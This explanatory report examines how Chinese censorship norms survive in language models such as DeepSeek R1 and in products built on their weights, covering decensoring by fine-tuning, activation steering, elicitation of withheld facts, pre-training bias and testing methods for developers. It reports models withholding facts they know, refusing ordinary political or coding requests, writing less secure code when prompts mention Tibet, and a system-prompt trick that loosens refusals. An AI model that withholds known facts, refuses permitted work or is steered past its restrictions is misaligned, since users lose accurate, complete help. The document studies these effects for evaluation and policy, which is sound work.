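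Hassan and colleagues compared R1, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful behaviour. MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as either of the others, in its reasoning and its answers. The blog post also includes the models' responses to requests for copyrighted song lyrics, ways to steal cars and a romance scam script. R1 and R1 1776 largely complied with all three, while MAI-DS-R1 declined them. These examples suggest that R1's protections were already weak before Perplexity changed it, but they are too few to show whether the change weakened them further.

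Microsoft's result probably comes more from the safety examples it added than from how it removed the censorship. Alongside the political examples, it trained the model on 110,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public collection, that covered safety and declining requests. Some of the improvement may come from refusing to reproduce copyrighted text rather than from refusing dangerous requests, because HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text. Even so, MAI-DS-R1 answered more political questions than the original R1 and refused more harmful requests, so a developer can improve one without sacrificing the other.

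### Whose answers replace the official ones?

Someone has to decide what a decensored model should say instead. In its article, DeepLearning.AI welcomes R1 1776 as an attempt to make a model reflect its user's values rather than its developer's. But a blogger argued in *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025) that Perplexity had "merely rebranded" the bias and that the name 1776 revealed a wish to impose a Western account.

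A model's name is poor evidence about its answers, and the claim that R1 1776 is still censored doesn't fit the test results. But the blogger has a point about neutrality. Historical evidence can settle some questions, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, but not whether Taiwan ought to be independent. A model can describe that dispute, but whoever writes the training answers chooses which arguments come first and which words to use. Perplexity made those choices for 40,000 prompts and hasn't published its sources, so nobody outside the company can review them.

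The choice of subjects may also have had an effect. Perplexity's list covered subjects that Beijing censors, many of them abuses or embarrassments. A model trained on tens of thousands of such answers might just become candid about China, or it might also become readier to criticise China than other countries with similar records. Researchers could test for this with matched questions like those in LineageEval if graders scored the answers for harshness as well as censorship.

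Using a well-known American model as the new teacher wouldn't guarantee neutrality either, because Waight and colleagues found that such models answer differently in Chinese and English. If a developer had one write replacement answers in both languages, the decensored model could learn two different accounts of the same event, with no refusal in either language to reveal the problem.

One alternative is to train models to be honest in general, without teaching them new political answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes training censored Chinese models on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. If a model became more open about the Uyghurs after such training, it would have to draw on what it already knew rather than on an answer the developer wrote. But its knowledge comes from its pre-training text, and as García-Ferrero and colleagues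 acknowledge about their own method, lifting a refusal can't supply facts or viewpoints that the text left out.

Their method can also make a model refuse more. By shifting the same 80B model's activations in the opposite direction, they raised its refusal rate on questions about politics around the world from 25% to as much as 72%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose only modestly. The test questions included whether Britain's health service is collapsing and whether the European Union would be better off with a different president. They present this as a feature for companies that want a chatbot to stay out of politics, but a government could use it to add its own censorship to a model someone else trained.

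## How deeply are the norms held?

Perplexity's retraining stopped R1 from refusing questions about China, but a state's norms can affect a model in other ways too. They can act at three depths, and researchers can test each one separately:

- **The habit of refusing.** The model knows the facts and could write them down, but it declines or gives an official statement. If nothing else is wrong, a small change to the model or the prompt should produce a full and accurate answer.
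- **The framing of a subject.** The model answers, but its choice of facts and words favours the state. The evidence would be a consistent tilt in answers that contain no refusal, for example between two languages.
- **What the model knows.** The facts are missing from the weights, or false ones have taken their place. A model with this problem would fail to produce the facts however anyone asked, and wouldn't recognise them in someone else's answer.

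Suppose someone asks how many people died in Beijing in June 1989. A model that has only a habit of refusing will decline, though it can give the usual estimates in other circumstances. A model with the state's framing might give an estimate and then write at length about the stability that followed. A model that never learned the estimates can only guess, so removing its refusals would make it less reliable.

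### The habit of refusing

Much of R1's censorship looks like a habit learned in post-training. V3, which comes from the same pre-trained model, censors less, and R1 itself usually answers once it starts to reason. Perplexity removed the refusals in English with fine-tuning alone.

The ease of removal is weaker evidence of shallow norms than it seems, because fine-tuning can easily overwrite most narrow behaviours of a language model. In the Taiwan experiment, 30 examples were enough to make a Qwen student start censoring, but that doesn't mean its earlier way of answering was superficial.

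Overwriting a behaviour can also leave it in place in cases the new training didn't cover. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* notes that Rager and colleagues still found refusals in line with the party's positions in supposedly decensored models. Counting refusals also doesn't measure what else changed. R1 1776 passed that test but made more factual errors than the original model.

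The comparison with V3 is better evidence because it concerns how the behaviour arose rather than how easily someone can replace it. However, the size of the gap is uncertain, since Perplexity measured far more censorship in V3 than Naseh and colleagues did.

### What R1 reasons about but leaves out

If a model only has a habit of refusing, the facts it leaves out of its answers should sometimes appear in its reasoning trace. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a June 2025 audit by researchers at the University of Southern California, looked for such cases. In February and March 2025, the researchers used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics as social issues in China. They took the topics from China Digital Times's archive of censored articles. For comparison, they also asked about 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the 2021 blockage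 of the Suez Canal.

Twelve of the 646 prompts got no answer. The API blocked four with an error message and returned blank text for the other eight. For every other prompt, the trace contained at least one of the topic's keywords, but in 72 cases (about 11%) the answer contained none of them. Those answers were mostly about criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics had such a case.

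In those 72 cases, R1 evidently recognised the subject and wrote about it before giving an answer about something else. But the measure misses a lot of censorship. For example, R1's speech about Taiwan would count as a relevant answer because it contains the word "Taiwan". The audit also can't show that the weights caused every case. The four error messages prove that DeepSeek was running a filter, and the company's servers could have changed other answers after the model wrote them.

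The researchers also tried to estimate what R1 would have said without censorship. They prompted V3 with each of R1's traces and compared V3's reply with R1's actual answer. On topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's answer 52 times. On broader subjects, R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 did on 49 topics and less often on 17. The researchers note that "innovation" is among the most common words in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

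This second comparison is much less convincing. V3 received only the trace, so it may have treated the text as a draft to review. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which are words a reviewer would use. V3 also censors some of these subjects, so its replies aren't an uncensored baseline.

### Knowledge that censored models withhold

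*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed* gives stronger evidence of withheld knowledge because its researchers counted individual facts. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects that Chinese models censor, including Falun Gong and the treatment of the Uyghurs. From these 960 questions, the researchers kept the 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and used 90 of them for the final test. They compiled a list of more than 1,500 correct facts by having GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, keeping facts that appeared at least three times and checking them with another model.

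They then asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times. They counted a fact as known if a model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, produced 26% of the facts by default and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects.

The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the extra facts must already have been in the weights. They also did not come from a Western model in some hidden way, since the training generally worked better when the censored models had written the examples themselves. Three larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, all scored below 30% for honesty by default and gave many more facts and fewer falsehoods under the most effective methods.

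The Qwen models could also detect false statements in their own answers. When the researchers gave a model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model rated the answer's accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. So on these subjects, the models retain both the facts and the official version, and they usually give the official version.

However, the 73% doesn't measure how much a censored model has learned about Chinese politics in general. The researchers preferred questions that Qwen3 sometimes answered truthfully, and those are the questions whose facts it is most likely to have learned. A fact that appears repeatedly in GPT-4.1-mini's outputs is also probably well known. A model could have learned about the "Tank Man" photograph but nothing about a protest in a provincial town. None of the methods removed every falsehood, and the study doesn't show whether the remaining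 ones came from missing knowledge or surviving censorship.

Withholding also works differently across models. R1 mostly stopped censoring once it began to reason, but turning reasoning on made no significant difference to the Qwen models' honesty. A method that gets candid answers from R1 may therefore not work on Qwen.

The researchers also found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, made the Qwen models more truthful about the censored subjects. When they kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones written by DeepSeek, the models became less truthful. This might mean that a censoring teacher's answers to ordinary questions can strengthen a student's censorship. But the result does little more than justify a larger test, because the researchers compared these datasets on only ten questions, and both teacher and student were Chinese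 models that already censored.

### Censored text in pre-training

A model first acquires its framing and knowledge from its pre-training text. Before chatbots became popular, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) showed how censorship could affect this stage. It studied two sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. One set came from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, and the other from Baidu Baike, a much larger Chinese encyclopedia that reviews every edit before publication.

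Words related to democracy were closer to negative words such as "chaos" in the Baidu Baike embeddings than in the Wikipedia embeddings, and words related to the Communist Party were closer to positive words. Yang and Roberts then used each set of embeddings to train classifiers that labelled news headlines as positive or negative, with the same labelled examples for both sets. The best Baidu Baike classifier was 82.8% accurate and its Wikipedia counterpart 81.6%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed no problem. But a Baidu Baike classifier labelled the headline "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative, while people and the matching Wikipedia classifier labelled it positive.

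Dissidents were the exception. The Baidu Baike embeddings didn't consistently place their names nearer to negative words, probably because the encyclopedia says so little about them. It has no page on the "June 4th Incident". Censored text therefore made the embeddings portray democracy more negatively and left them with little information about dissidents. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of censorship from that of every other difference between the two encyclopedias.

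The text that language models learn from includes plenty of state media. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, Waight and colleagues matched under 2% of all documents to news scripted or curated by the state, but up to 24% of those that mention particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

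Waight and colleagues tested how state-controlled news affects a model by continuing the pre-training of Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included little Chinese. They trained each version on up to 64,000 documents of a single kind: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave each model standard post-training in English.

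After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country". The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese.

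This is the best evidence that framing learned in pre-training can survive ordinary post-training. But the post-training was in English and didn't try to correct the framing. The articles were also concentrated at the end of pre-training, whereas in a commercial model's training data they are scattered among billions of other documents. Waight and colleagues say they can't tell how closely their experiment resembles what companies do.

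State media may matter even more in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. A developer who wants a model to discuss Xinjiang candidly has far less independent text to draw on in Uyghur than in English.

### How much reaches models from other countries?

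Many of the same web pages go into American models. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They asked the models about 1,147 sensitive subjects, 500 of them people China had detained, and about 491 random nouns as a control. Each subject came up ten times in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, and ten times in Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording was otherwise the same, so differences in translation can't explain the results.

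In one example, ChatGPT's Simplified Chinese answer about the Uyghurs described their festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its Traditional Chinese answer described camps, surveillance and genocide.

The overall results are less clear than that example. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia, then used it to judge whether answers resembled censored text. For questions in Chinese, four of the seven models gave significantly more censored-looking answers in Simplified characters than in Traditional. Llama 3.2, one of the four, also showed a difference on the random nouns, so the result is clear only for GPT-4o and two Gemini models. The two Claude models did the opposite, giving almost no censored-looking answers in Simplified and many in Traditional.

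Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of bias in every model, but they counted any significant difference in refusals between the scripts as evidence, whichever script had more. If censored text had made the models more evasive in Simplified Chinese, one would expect more refusals in that script, but together they refused 7,850 times in Simplified and 9,835 times in Traditional. The study shows that the script alone can change an answer, but not that every American model has absorbed the same bias.

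Waight and colleagues found a more consistent pattern by comparing Chinese with English. A judge model rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Claude Opus, at 88.2%, also showed a larger gap than the smaller Claude Sonnet. The effect extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, the less free a country's press was, the more favourable the models tended to be to its government in that language. Other differences between those countries could contribute to this correlation.

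Messing, one of the study's authors, repeated parts of it on 2026 models and found that the pattern persisted. A model judge also ranked nine current models by how favourable their answers were to China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both Chinese and English. The ranking comes from an informal blog post. Waight and colleagues disclose that Messing has since accepted a job at Google DeepMind, a competitor of DeepSeek.

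V4 Pro's position in English suggests that pre-training text doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's framing. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for a DeepSeek model that was more slanted on Taiwan in English than in Chinese. If the slant came only from Chinese web text, it should have been at least as strong in Chinese. The paper suggests that DeepSeek may have tuned its English answers for foreign audiences, but calls this speculative. A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek trained the model on approved answers in both languages, and that this changed its English answers more because the approved answers were further from what it would otherwise have said in English. In either case, post-training would have changed the framing as well as the refusals.

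### Why decensoring may leave the framing

State media can affect how a model treats many subjects that nobody would put on a list of censored topics like Perplexity's, such as how China's legislature works or whether a five-year plan succeeded. Retraining the model on the listed topics may not change its answers on these other subjects.

If a developer corrects a model's framing mostly in English, its Chinese answers may change less than its English answers, because it learned to answer in Chinese mostly from Chinese text. This is a prediction, since the tests of R1 1776 measured refusals, accuracy and relevance but not how its framing differed between languages. Asking R1 and R1 1776 the same questions in Chinese and English, using only questions that both models answer, would show whether the difference in framing had narrowed.

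Missing knowledge is a different problem. Fine-tuning can teach a model particular facts, but a developer has to know which ones are missing.

A Western teacher's answers can have the same framing, because they may be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. A developer could have the teacher write in English and then translate the answers. Ahmed and colleagues tried a similar approach, asking in English for an answer in Chinese, which reduced the bias in most models but didn't remove it. Translating a finished English answer might work better because the model would choose the facts before writing any Chinese.

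### Political words and insecure code

The norms may also affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a prompt changed the quality of R1's code. CrowdStrike gave the model programming tasks with and without irrelevant details about who the code was for. It ran the open weights directly, so DeepSeek's filters could not have caused the change.

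R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive details. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When the code was for Falun Gong, R1 refused to write it 45% of the time. In many of those cases, R1 had already planned the program in its reasoning trace, so it could have done the task.

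CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it benefits from a finding that a popular Chinese model is dangerous in ways customers can't easily see. Comparing a prompt about an industrial control system in Tibet with a plain prompt also changes two things at once, and the industrial setting could itself make secure code harder to write. The fairest comparison is with the same control system in a place that Beijing doesn't consider sensitive.

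CrowdStrike considers the effect, if it is real, more likely to be a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage of groups that Beijing opposes. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to react negatively to words such as "Falun Gong" in political questions, and the reaction may then have spread to programming. Sabotage by this method would also be very inefficient, because nearly three-quarters of the code for Tibet had no serious flaw and an attacker would still have to find the programs that did.

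Censorship training may have the side effect of making R1 less careful when a programming task mentions Tibet. This is plausible because the student in the Taiwan experiment also began to skip its reasoning more often on science questions. Testing R1 1776 could help identify the cause. If its code is equally secure with and without the political words, the cause is probably R1's censorship training. If the difference remains, the cause may be an association from pre-training, where Tibet often appears in text about conflict.

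A developer who uses R1 as a teacher model for programming probably faces little direct risk, because few programming tasks mention Tibet. The risk is greater for someone who runs R1 itself to write software for a Tibetan or Uyghur organisation.

### Neither a mask nor an essence

Lin argues that R1's censorship is "a substantial but partly editable component of the learned policy", where "policy" means the way the model responds to prompts. He rejects both the view that the censorship is a removable layer over a neutral model and the view that it can't be changed. His argument relies on other people's results, mainly the decensored versions of R1, rather than a new experiment.

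The results support his claim that the norms are neither a mask nor an essence. R1 1776 became less accurate on the subjects it had been trained to discuss, whereas removing a mask would have changed nothing else. Perplexity's retraining also eliminated the refusals in English, which it could not have done if the norms were an essence, and other researchers drew out facts that censored models normally withhold.

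How much a developer can edit the norms depends on how deeply they are held. The refusals were completely editable on the English prompts that Naseh and colleagues used. The models already had many of the well-known facts, so those needed no editing. The least is known about the framing, which may be the hardest to change because it comes from a much larger body of text and there is no obvious sign when it remains.

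Lin also argues that there is no neutral model to recover, since pre-training text has its own omissions and biases. The experiments with Llama 2 support him, because training on ordinary Chinese web text made the model more favourable to the Chinese government even with the identified state news removed. If a developer removed every trace of DeepSeek's post-training from R1, the result would still reflect what Chinese censors had allowed people to publish.

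## Do products built on Chinese open weights keep the norms, and how can a developer check?

Companies that build products on Chinese weights usually train the model to improve its Japanese or its coding, not to change its politics. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) tested four such products, all Japanese models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two never refused or hedged on political questions, and the other two did so 11% and 35.7% of the time.

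### What later training leaves alone

The product's weights are the starting weights plus whatever the company's own training changed:

$$\theta_{\text{product}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \Delta.$$

The company trains the model only to do better on the company's data, and this training produces $\Delta$. If the data are Japanese encyclopedia articles and novels, almost nothing in them rewards or penalises an answer about Taiwan's independence. That answer changes only as a side effect, so it may weaken or stay the same.

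Leaving politics out of the training data therefore has opposite effects in distillation and in building on existing weights. An American student model will probably keep its own answer about Taiwan unless the teacher's text changes it, while a product built on Qwen will probably keep Qwen's answer.

Some developers copy the original company's post-training even more directly. The Japanese company rinna trained the pre-trained Qwen2.5-32B on more Japanese, which didn't teach it to follow instructions. As Featherless AI's *qwen2.5-bakeneko-32b-instruct* explains, rinna then subtracted Qwen's pre-trained weights from its instruction-tuned weights and added the difference, called a chat vector, to the Japanese model:

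$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Japanese}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{pre-trained}}).$$

The chat vector contains everything that Alibaba's post-training changed, including any political norms. Adding it requires no training text, so there are no answers about Taiwan to filter out. The norms may work somewhat differently afterwards, because the Japanese training has changed the weights that the vector is added to.

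### The Japanese test

Ito and Takaguchi asked models 300 questions in Chinese, taken from a test created by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. The questions covered the three plainly political risks in China's rules. To measure refusals and hedging, they counted phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "As an AI language model". Besides the four products, they tested 17 Chinese models, which refused or hedged 40.7% of the time on average, and four of Meta's Llama models, which averaged 5.8%.

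The wording of some answers is more revealing than the rates. The product with the 35.7% rate called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". The one with the 11% rate cited China's constitution and called Taiwan an inseparable part of China. A model is unlikely to have learned either answer from Japanese novels, so both probably came from the Chinese weights.

The refusal rates are harder to interpret because many of the questions are harmful requests. One asks how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious model from any country might refuse to answer it. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of the questions, a higher rate than three of the four Japanese products.

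The two scores of zero are uncertain too, because a phrase count misses official statements that contain no apology and the researchers cut every answer off at 100 tokens. When they read individual answers, they found much less of the official line in these two products, but they can't explain the difference, since all four products had further pre-training on Japanese text.

The products may differ because they started from different versions of Qwen. A pre-trained Qwen might censor less than an instruction-tuned one, so products built on it would have inherited less censorship. Outsiders can't check this, because Ito and Takaguchi withheld the products' names and didn't compare each product with its own starting model. The test does show that knowing a product is built on Qwen isn't enough to tell whether it censors, so each product needs its own test.

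### Four products and their origins

| Product | Starting weights | Does the developer name them? | What the developer reports testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | DeepSeek V3, according to outside inspection | No | Japanese culture and history, reasoning, mathematics, following instructions |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | Southeast Asian languages and culture, toxicity, following instructions |
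| ABEJA QwQ-32B Reasoning | Qwen2.5-32B, plus a chat vector from QwQ-32B | Yes, as the Qwen series | Japanese conversation, comparisons with OpenAI's models |
| Cursor Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Yes, but not at launch | Programming |

None of these developers reports testing its product's political answers, and nobody else appears to have published such a test for any named product. So it isn't known whether any of the four products has kept the norms of the Chinese model it was built on.

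Rakuten (2026) released its model in March, calling it Japan's largest high-performance model. GENIAC, a government programme, paid part of the training cost. The announcement credits "the best from the open source community". Neither it nor Rakuten's model card mentions DeepSeek, though the card gives the same total of 671 billion weights as DeepSeek's R1. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the configuration files showed DeepSeek V3 was the base. The closest thing to confirmation from Rakuten is *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, the page for a compressed copy, which lists the architecture as DeepSeek-V3. The account that posted it appears to belong to a member of Rakuten's organisation on Hugging Face.

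A company could copy another model's architecture and train new weights. Comparing the two sets of published weights would settle whether Rakuten's model was built from V3. For *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, the independent developer TylorShine has already subtracted the weights of a version of V3 from those of Rakuten's model and added the difference to R1, a method that makes sense only if the models share an origin.

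Singapore's national AI programme is more open about its sources. It adopted Qwen for its SEA-LION family in 2025 after using Meta's models, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the model card for a May 2026 version, names Qwen3.6-27B as the starting model. The programme also used token probabilities to distil a much larger Qwen model into this version, so norms could have passed to it through both the starting weights and the teacher. The further training covered English and seven Southeast Asian languages but not Chinese, which many Singaporeans speak. The card warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to users.

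AI Singapore has also built a SEA-LION model on Google's Gemma 3, as Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes, so developers can compare it with the Qwen version. If the Qwen version gave Beijing's position on the South China Sea and the Gemma version didn't, the base model would be the likely cause, although the two also differ in their later training.

ABEJA, a Japanese company that also had GENIAC support, discloses that it used the Qwen series. Featherless AI's *ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese-v1.0* (2025) reports that ABEJA made its reasoning model by training Qwen2.5 further on Japanese and adding a chat vector from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. NEDO, the state agency that runs GENIAC with the economy ministry, reports that the model beat GPT-4o, but that result doesn't show whether the model is politically slanted. QwQ-32B openly refused almost none of the R1 prompts, so a test of ABEJA's model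 should look mainly for slanted answers.

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, did not mention in its launch announcement for Composer 2 that the model was built on Kimi. One of its founders later called this "a miss", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Rush confirms in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, continued its pre-training mostly on code and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the computing went into its own additional training. That share is a poor measure of how much of Kimi's political bias remains, because a model can be trained on a vast amount of code without any training on questions about topics such as Xinjiang.

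### The argument over bans

Some American officials see Chinese models as a channel for Beijing's views. Their bigger fear, according to CTGT's founder Cyril Gorlla in Semafor, is that widespread use could gradually lead American society to adopt Beijing's worldview. Gorlla's account is second-hand, and he sells models to worried companies, but it is consistent with the government's instruction to CAISI to test for party narratives. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* raises a related concern, that a model's restrictions can pass into other products without users knowing. Rakuten and Cursor make that more plausible, because a customer who read only their launch announcements wouldn't have known which model each product was built on.

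By contrast, Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that CTGT's result casts doubt on whether a ban makes sense, because the models are "raw materials". Albergotti, who wrote the article, also thinks the risk is smaller than some believe. He adds that if developers can remove censorship so easily, they can also remove protections against hacking.

CTGT's result is a weak argument against restricting the weights, though, because its student started from an American model and learned only finance from DeepSeek. The Japanese test is closer to the case that a ban would address, and one of its four products came near the average for Chinese models. But two of the products never refused, and decensoring can remove refusals from the others, so the test is also a weak argument for a blanket ban. It better supports requiring developers to name their starting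 model and publish a political test.

Chinese companies and officials have said little about this particular charge. DeepSeek didn't respond to Semafor. Beijing generally promotes open models, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation meant to spread Chinese AI abroad. However, China's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models. The current standards don't clearly apply their political tests to exported weights. If the new rules did, companies would have to comply with state norms before releasing those weights.

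The United States had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It also had not put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over allegations that they distilled American models. It was relying on bans in government purchasing, while American companies added technical defences against distillation. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. China's Foreign Ministry responded by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". The rule concerns chips, so it does not stop American companies from downloading and running Chinese weights.

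American allies and partners differ in how they treat Chinese models. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Censors Tiananmen Content, Shares Data with Beijing* (2025) lists bans on DeepSeek by Taiwan and several American government bodies, and its removal from Italian app stores. This source is weak because it is an AI-generated summary, and it doesn't give the scope of the bans. Removing an app also has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. Japan and Singapore, meanwhile, have paid for models built on Chinese weights.

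### Choosing questions for a check

A developer can learn more from a few days of testing than from knowing which models a model was derived from. The first step is to pair each sensitive question with a matching one about another country. For example, the developer could pair the request for false information to support Uyghur independence with the same request about Catalan independence.

A developer can start with the 152 pairs in CTGT's LineageEval and add subjects it lacks. A reader replying to cgorlla on Hacker News was surprised to find nothing in it about Hong Kong or the invasion of Ukraine. Subjects that matter to the product's customers are just as important. For example, an American list of sensitive subjects could easily omit the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, but Dai-ichi Life Research Institute (2025) found that DeepSeek asserted China's claim to them.

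The developer should ask every question in Chinese, English, and whatever language the customers speak. The Japanese test used only Chinese, which is a good way to find norms that remain in the weights, but most users of the tested products will write in Japanese.

The test should also use the product's own chat template and system prompt, since small changes to either can affect the model's answers. In the same Hacker News discussion, one reader reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro discussed the events at Tiananmen more than half the time when given a system prompt identifying it as Claude. This is only an anecdote, but testing the configuration that customers will get takes little effort.

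Each question needs several runs. Ablove and colleagues found that questions that triggered a trained refusal did so in about 60% of runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the refusal 40% of the time, while five independent runs would all miss it only about 1% of the time ($0.4^5$).

### Scoring the answers

A developer should score refusals, template answers and slanted answers separately. If further training turned 50 refusals into 50 template answers about national unity, a count of refusals alone would wrongly suggest a great improvement. To measure slant, the developer should list in advance the facts a good answer would contain, such as the detention camps in an answer about Xinjiang, and then check each answer for them.

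The developer should run the same test on the starting model. Let $c$ be a model's average censorship score on the questions about China and $k$ its average on the matched questions. The change due to the developer's training is

$$D = (c_{\text{product}} - k_{\text{product}}) - (c_{\text{start}} - k_{\text{start}}).$$

Suppose the starting model scores 70 on China questions and 25 on the others, and the product scores 50 and 20. The gap has fallen from 45 points to 30, so $D = -15$. The training helped, but the product still censors China questions far more than the others. A $D$ of zero was a good result for CTGT's student because it started from an American model with almost no political gap. If a product starts from a heavily censored Qwen model, the same result means the whole gap remains. The developer should therefore report the remaining gap as well as the change.

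Some answers will change by chance. Suppose a product censors 10 questions that its starting model answered, and answers 2 that the starting model censored. If the training made no difference, each of those 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

$$2 \times \frac{66 + 12 + 1}{2^{12}} \approx 3.9\%.$$

That is reasonable evidence that the training made the product more censored, though the developer should still read the 12 answers.

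Language models can do most of the scoring, but a judge model may have the same gaps as the model it is checking. A judge that learned little about a protest in a provincial town won't flag an answer that leaves the protest out. Using judges from several model families reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because they may all have been trained on the same web pages.

People therefore need to score some answers too, including answers that every judge passed. Suppose the judges pass 1,000 answers and people find slant in 3 of a random 100 of them. The best estimate is that the judges missed about 30 slanted answers, but with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 6 to 85.

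A developer with the weights can also use Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of activations to look for subjects that nobody thought to test. In another of their tests of Qwen2.5, China-sensitive politics ranked first among all the prompt groups, while in Llama 2 the same group fell below the average for harmless prompts. The researchers interpret the Qwen result as a sign of deliberately installed behaviour, but activations can't show what Alibaba intended. The method can suggest where to look, but the developer still has to read the model's answers.

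### How many questions are enough?

The answer depends on how rare the censorship is. Assume that a product censors 0.3% of sensitive questions, about the rate that Naseh and colleagues found in R1's students, and that the test questions are a random sample of them. The chance that 152 questions reveal no case at all is

$$(1 - 0.003)^{152} \approx 63\%.$$

A developer who finds nothing can work backwards. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

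$$1 - 0.05^{1/152} \approx 2\%.$$

A developer who finds no cases in 152 questions can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one case when the true rate is 0.3%, the developer needs about 1,000 different questions. Asking the same 152 questions seven times isn't a substitute, because the product may censor a subject they don't cover.

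Whether 2% is low enough depends on the product. A programming tool may get a few political questions a day. A service that answers 100,000 questions a day about Chinese politics could give 2,000 censored answers at that rate.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who adds a Chinese teacher's answers, as AI Singapore did, should filter them before training. As an illustration, assume a set of 800,000 samples, of which 0.1% concern sensitive subjects, and a filter that misses 5% of those:

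$$800{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 40.$$

All three inputs are assumptions, and only the size of the set comes from a real case, DeepSeek's distillation of R1. Under these assumptions, at most 40 censored answers remain, and there may be fewer because the teacher may have answered some of the questions frankly.

Forty is more than the ten censored answers that were enough in the Taiwan experiment, but it is a share of the data about 200 times smaller. That experiment didn't show whether the number or the share matters.

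A developer can test the filter by planting a few hundred known censored answers in the data, including official statements that avoid the obvious keywords, and counting how many get through. This works better than reading through part of the filtered data. With 40 sensitive samples left among nearly 800,000, someone who reads a random 1,000 has about a 95% chance of finding none. After the test, the developer can remove the planted answers, train the product and run the matched questions again, because the filter's miss rate doesn't measure what the product learned from the sensitive samples that remained.
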